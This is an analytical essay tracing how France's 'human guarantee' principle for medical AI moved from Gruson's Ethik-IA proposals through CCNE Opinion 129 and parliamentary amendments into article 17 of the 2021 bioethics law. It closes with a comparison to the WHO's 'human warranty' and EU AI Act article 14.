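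The review panel guards better against deference to the AI, because it draws some files at random without waiting for anyone to have doubts. The dental college also hides the AI's answer from its reviewers, which should help, although clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues behaved differently just because they knew an AI had withheld its view.

A panel could measure doctors' deference to the algorithm if they recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the algorithm's. Gruson's plan did not include this step. Without it, the panel could not tell from the file whether a doctor had dropped a correct diagnosis to follow the algorithm or had agreed with it from the start.

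## Opinion 129 and the law that followed

When Gruson defended the human guarantee before Parliament in October 2018, the CCNE had already recommended it in Opinion 129, its contribution to the new bioethics law.

### From the mission letter to the opinion

On 22 March 2018 the president of the CCNE, Jean-François Delfraissy, asked Claude Kirchner and David Gruson to lead a group on digital technology and health. Only Kirchner was a member of the committee. In his mission letter, which the group reprinted in its report, Delfraissy asked mainly for a list of questions and ethical issues, but also for ideas for "positive regulation", a term from the title of Ethik-IA's five keys. The committee was therefore using some of Gruson's vocabulary before the group held its first hearing.

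The group had 20 members and two associates. Only three sat on the CCNE, and most of the others came from ministries, public bodies and research. Between April and June it held nearly thirty meetings and hearings. One witness came from Ethik-IA and two from the Société française de télémédecine, Ethik-IA's partner in planning human guarantee telemedicine. The group also heard from hospital federations, a doctors' union and others with no obvious link to Ethik-IA.

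The author of the principle openly co-led the group that recommended it, and the report credits Ethik-IA and reprints the five keys. The recommendation was therefore not an independent assessment, and the report's chapter on regulation does not compare the human guarantee with other ways of keeping people in control.

Kirchner and Gruson presented a preliminary report to the CCNE on 5 and 10 July. The committee was then writing its opinion on the whole bioethics law, from embryo research to the end of life. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 18* (2018), the committee had eleven half-days of full meetings for the whole opinion, so its 40 members probably had little time to discuss the human guarantee.

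The committee adopted the opinion on 18 September and published it on the morning of 25 September. That afternoon Delfraissy told members of parliament that it represented "majority assent" rather than a consensus. He urged them to read beyond assisted reproduction and the end of life, the only two subjects that interested the press.

The working group's final report came out on 19 November, eight weeks after the opinion. It includes a letter of 16 November in which Delfraissy wrote that the opinion had "very largely" taken up the group's recommendations. He named the human guarantee as one of the new ideas. He said the committee had also given more weight to people without access to digital tools, such as some elderly patients. It had turned down the group's proposal to make the CCNE itself responsible for digital ethics in general, but had offered to help set up a specialised committee.

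### The two risks

Opinion 129, published as the CCNE's *Contribution du Comité consultatif national d’éthique à la révision de la loi* (2018), names two major ethical risks of medicine that relies on algorithms. Patients may lose much of their say in their own care when an algorithm proposes the decisions. Doctors may also give less weight to individual circumstances if they routinely reason from models.

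Both risks come from the working group, and Gruson described them to Parliament a month later. The committee edited the second. The group had written about models whose limits might prevent them from taking account of a patient's characteristics and preferences. In the opinion, the models "may be calibrated" in a way that limits how far they consider those characteristics. This correctly suggests that a design choice can lead a model to neglect unusual patients. But the edit also dropped patients' preferences, which matter even when a model fits the patient's illness perfectly.

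The committee also raises a difficulty that the human guarantee does not solve. In one of its imaginary cases, a doctor using a digital system wonders whether anyone could blame them for considering things other than its recommendation. The committee reports a consensus, at least in France, that a human should make the final decision. It then asks whether doctors have the training to understand how the system reached its proposal. In another case, a medical student asks whether the course will have taught them enough "if I have to take back control". The committee calls for better training but does not make it a condition of using an algorithm.

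### How the wording changed

Opinion 129 describes the human guarantee twice, in a detailed section on the future law (6.2) and in a list of main proposals at the end of the chapter. The two descriptions differ from each other and from Ethik-IA's text.

| | Ethik-IA's second key | Opinion 129, section 6.2 | Opinion 129, main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in health | Digital technology in health | Every use of digital technology in health |
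| Regular checks, targeted and random | Must take place | Could take place | Not mentioned |
| Second look by a human doctor, on request | Must be available | Could be available | Not mentioned |
| Health professional's final control | Not mentioned | Could form part of the guarantee | Not mentioned |
| Contact with a person who can give patients their information | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Must be available |

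Section 6.2 keeps both forms of review almost word for word, but it changes "must" to "could", which turns two requirements into examples. A hospital that never checked its algorithm would be breaking the principle in Ethik-IA's text, whereas under section 6.2 it could say that it had chosen another method.

The professional's final control partly fills a gap in Ethik-IA's key, which does not require anyone to approve a proposal before it takes effect. Under section 6.2, health professionals, together with the patient, must be able to make the decision that suits each situation. This protects a doctor who wants to overrule the algorithm, but it helps much less when the doctor trusts a wrong answer, as many did in the experiments on automation bias.

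It is not clear who made these changes. The final report of the CCNE working group also uses "could" and includes the professional's final control, but it appeared after the opinion. The group may have softened its own text before July, in which case Gruson helped to weaken his own proposal, or it may have copied the committee's version in the autumn.

The change from "AI" to "digital technology" makes the principle hard to apply, because the committee's definition covers every digital process connected with health, with or without AI. Read literally, the main proposal would require human supervision of an online appointment system. Section 6.2 is more practical because its regular checks apply only to algorithms that help with decisions.

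The right to human contact is new. Patients could, at any time, reach a person able to pass on all the information about their care. This responds to the fear of dehumanised medicine raised in the public consultation, and it would help patients who cannot use digital tools. But the person need not be a doctor or have an opinion about the algorithm. In the earlier example of the patient with diabetes and blurred vision, a receptionist who read out the software's result would satisfy this right without bringing the patient any closer to a correct diagnosis.

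The main proposals mention "human supervision" and human contact, but not the checks or the second look. A member of parliament who read only those proposals would not have seen either, which may have made it easier to leave both out of the law.

### What the Constitutional Council had decided

In Opinion 129, the CCNE also asks that doctors tell patients before using an algorithm to help with a decision. In support, it cites decision 2018-765 DC, on the 2018 data protection law, by the Constitutional Council, the body that rules on whether French laws respect the constitution. The Council had said that a public authority must inform a person when it bases a decision about them on an algorithm.

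The committee concluded that informing patients "seems" consistent with this. It argued by analogy, but a patient can refuse the treatment a doctor proposes, whereas an authority that denies someone a benefit imposes its decision.

Another part of the decision is closer to the human guarantee. As the CCNE working group summarised it, an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules unless the person responsible controls and validates it and can explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled the case. The group read this as a call for human supervision. It did not think the Council meant to forbid every system with some autonomy, since hospitals already used them in their technical departments.

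This standard is stricter than Gruson's in one respect. The Council wanted the person affected to receive an explanation, whereas Gruson's review panel can judge an algorithm by its results without knowing how it works. Opinion 129's digital chapter omits this part of the decision.

### Restraint and a new principle

Opinion 129 asks Parliament to show "the greatest restraint" in regulating digital health and, in the next paragraph, to write a new principle into law. In its main proposals, it goes further and says that blocking the technology with regulation would be unethical, given how much it could improve care.

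The two requests are compatible if the law is very short. As in Gruson's plan, Parliament would state the principle and leave the rest to soft law, perhaps under the supervision of the HAS. The working group said that its preference for restraint should not rule out all legislation.

But the committee had made the two reviews optional, so neither the law nor the opinion would oblige a hospital to carry them out. The opinion also gives a rather weak reason for legislating, which is that the principle would let France be an international forerunner. That would benefit France's reputation more than it would help misdiagnosed patients. A better reason would have been that hospitals under financial pressure may skip optional reviews, but this would also have been a reason to make the reviews compulsory.

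### The debate on article 11

Article 11 of the government's bioethics bill dealt with algorithms. On 4 September 2019 the special committee examining the bill heard Gruson, Kirchner and Serge Uzan of the Ordre des médecins.

Gruson called the article balanced and said it followed the CCNE's recommendations fairly directly. According to the Assemblée nationale record, he said the duty to inform patients translated the human guarantee into law. In the five keys, informing patients had been a separate rule from the human guarantee. If informing the patient was enough to count as a human guarantee, Parliament could adopt the principle without requiring anyone to review an algorithm.

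He did see room for improvement in the bill, which he said had reduced the principle to its function. Members who wanted more protection could make the principle explicit by adding the phrase "garantie humaine". He also suggested that the government report to Parliament every year on how it was encouraging hospitals to apply the principle, including whether review panels existed, whether training was developing and whether the ministry was paying for research. He thought a review every seven years was far too slow for AI.

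The annual report was the more useful suggestion. Adding two words to the law might have influenced how judges and the HAS interpreted it, but would not have specified what hospitals had to do. A yearly count of the panels in operation would have shown whether the soft approach was succeeding. Gruson also told the members that in July he had joined Jouve, a French company with its own data centres. He therefore had a professional interest in how France regulated digital technology, as well as an interest in the principle he had invented.

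Uzan was much less satisfied. He said the bill expected doctors to explain to patients how an algorithm worked, but the vast majority could not do so because nobody had trained them. In his view, someone else would have to make the algorithm safe beforehand and improve the instructions that came with it. He found the article too short and its treatment of AI offhand.

Thibault Bazin, a member of parliament, also found the article thin compared with the attention that the CCNE had given to AI. He did not think the text would inspire confidence, and he asked who would certify these tools. Uzan suggested the HAS.

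### What Parliament removed

The bill originally required more human control than the final law. *Amendement n° 2322* (Berta, 2019), from one of the rapporteurs responsible for guiding the bill through Parliament, tightened a rule on changes to an algorithm's settings so that nobody could adapt them without a health professional. The rule would have given doctors some influence over the system itself, although a doctor who is present when the settings are changed may not be able to predict the effects.

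*Amendement n° 1469* (Berta, 2020) then rewrote the article. The new version required professionals to make sure patients knew about the algorithm beforehand. It also required a record of what the system had done and which data it had used. That record would have helped a review panel, which needs to know what the algorithm proposed to compare it with its own view.

At one stage the bill also said that no medical decision could rest solely on an algorithm. This was the closest the bill came to the professional's final control described in Opinion 129. In May 2021 members of the Assemblée nationale adopted *Amendement n° 1042*, which removed that sentence, limited the article to medical devices that had learned from large amounts of data, and left the health minister to specify which ones.

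Members also disagreed about when to inform the patient. Isaac-Sibille (2021), in *Amendement n° 418*, proposed deleting the word "beforehand", arguing that informing every patient before every procedure did not fit how health professionals work together. This is a problem in radiology, where software may sort or analyse images before any doctor has met the patient. The amendment lapsed without a vote, but the final law does not contain the word.

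Bazin tried again to get a quality label with *Amendement n° 1286* (Bazin and Door, 2021), which would have covered all techniques that process large amounts of data and was meant to reassure patients and professionals. The Assemblée rejected it in June 2021. By then few members were paying attention to the article. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Derrière la PMA se cache l’IA* counted about ten amendments on it, out of 1,844 for that reading of the bill.

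### The law of 2 August 2021

Article 11 of the bill became article 17 of the law, which added article L. 4001-3 to the public health code. The text in the Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (2021) has four parts:

- A health professional who decides to use such a device for prevention, diagnosis or care makes sure that the patient has been told about it. Where relevant, the patient also learns what interpretation came out of it.
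- The other health professionals concerned must know about the algorithm, and have access to the patient's data and the results.
- The designers make sure that users can get an explanation of how the algorithm works.
- The health minister decides which devices the article covers and how professionals may use them, after consulting the HAS and the data protection authority.

The article does not contain the phrase *garantie humaine*. It does not require regular checks of an algorithm's proposals or give anyone a right to a second human look. It also omits the professional's final control, the right to human contact and Gruson's annual report.

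Suppose the GP in the earlier example photographs the patient's retina in 2022, and the minister's list covers the software. The GP must make sure that the patient knows about the software and, where relevant, its finding. An ophthalmologist involved in the patient's care must have access to the photograph and the result. The manufacturer must make sure that the software's workings can be explained to the GP. But article 17 does not require anyone to find a second doctor if the patient doubts the result, and it does not require the practice to reread any files, even after years of using the software.

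The duty on designers is stronger than anything in the five keys, which do not require explanations. It also partly answers Uzan, because explaining the algorithm now starts with the people who built it. But the law does not specify how good the explanation must be. A general description of how a neural network learns would be of little use to a GP who wants to know why the network missed a bleeding vessel.

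Many people nevertheless credit the law with adopting Gruson's principle. *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reported that article 17 enshrines the human guarantee, and quoted a lawyer who described it as humans keeping control of the machine. The abstract of an earlier interview with Gruson, *Vers la régulation de l'intelligence artificielle par la garantie humaine*, said that article 11 introduced the human guarantee, including human intervention in how the AI operates. That claim was more accurate, because the 2019 bill it described still required a professional to be involved in changing the settings.

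The generous reading has some merit, because the law assumes that a professional decides to use the device and gives doctors information they need to question the result. But it does not require them to question it. Gruson's principle influenced article 17, but Parliament adopted the duty to inform patients and left out the reviews.

### Human warranty and human oversight

Gruson told the 2019 hearing that the European Commission and the World Health Organization (WHO) had taken up the idea. The WHO's guidance on AI for health, published in June 2021, calls it "human warranty" and describes it as evaluation by patients and clinicians during the technology's development and deployment, with points of human supervision before and after the algorithm. This is closer to Gruson's idea than the French law is, because patients take part in the evaluation and it continues once the product is in use.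 But WHO guidance does not bind any country.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, and Gruson presents its article 14 as recognition of his principle. The article uses the more common term "human oversight". It will require manufacturers to design high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, so that people can supervise them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, a danger that neither the five keys nor the French law mentions.

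Article 14 shares Gruson's general aim but uses a different method. It concerns the design of the product and the person supervising it, and requires neither a panel to reread a sample of files nor a second medical opinion for patients. Governments and ethicists were discussing human control of AI well before 2018, so the resemblance does not show that the article came from France.
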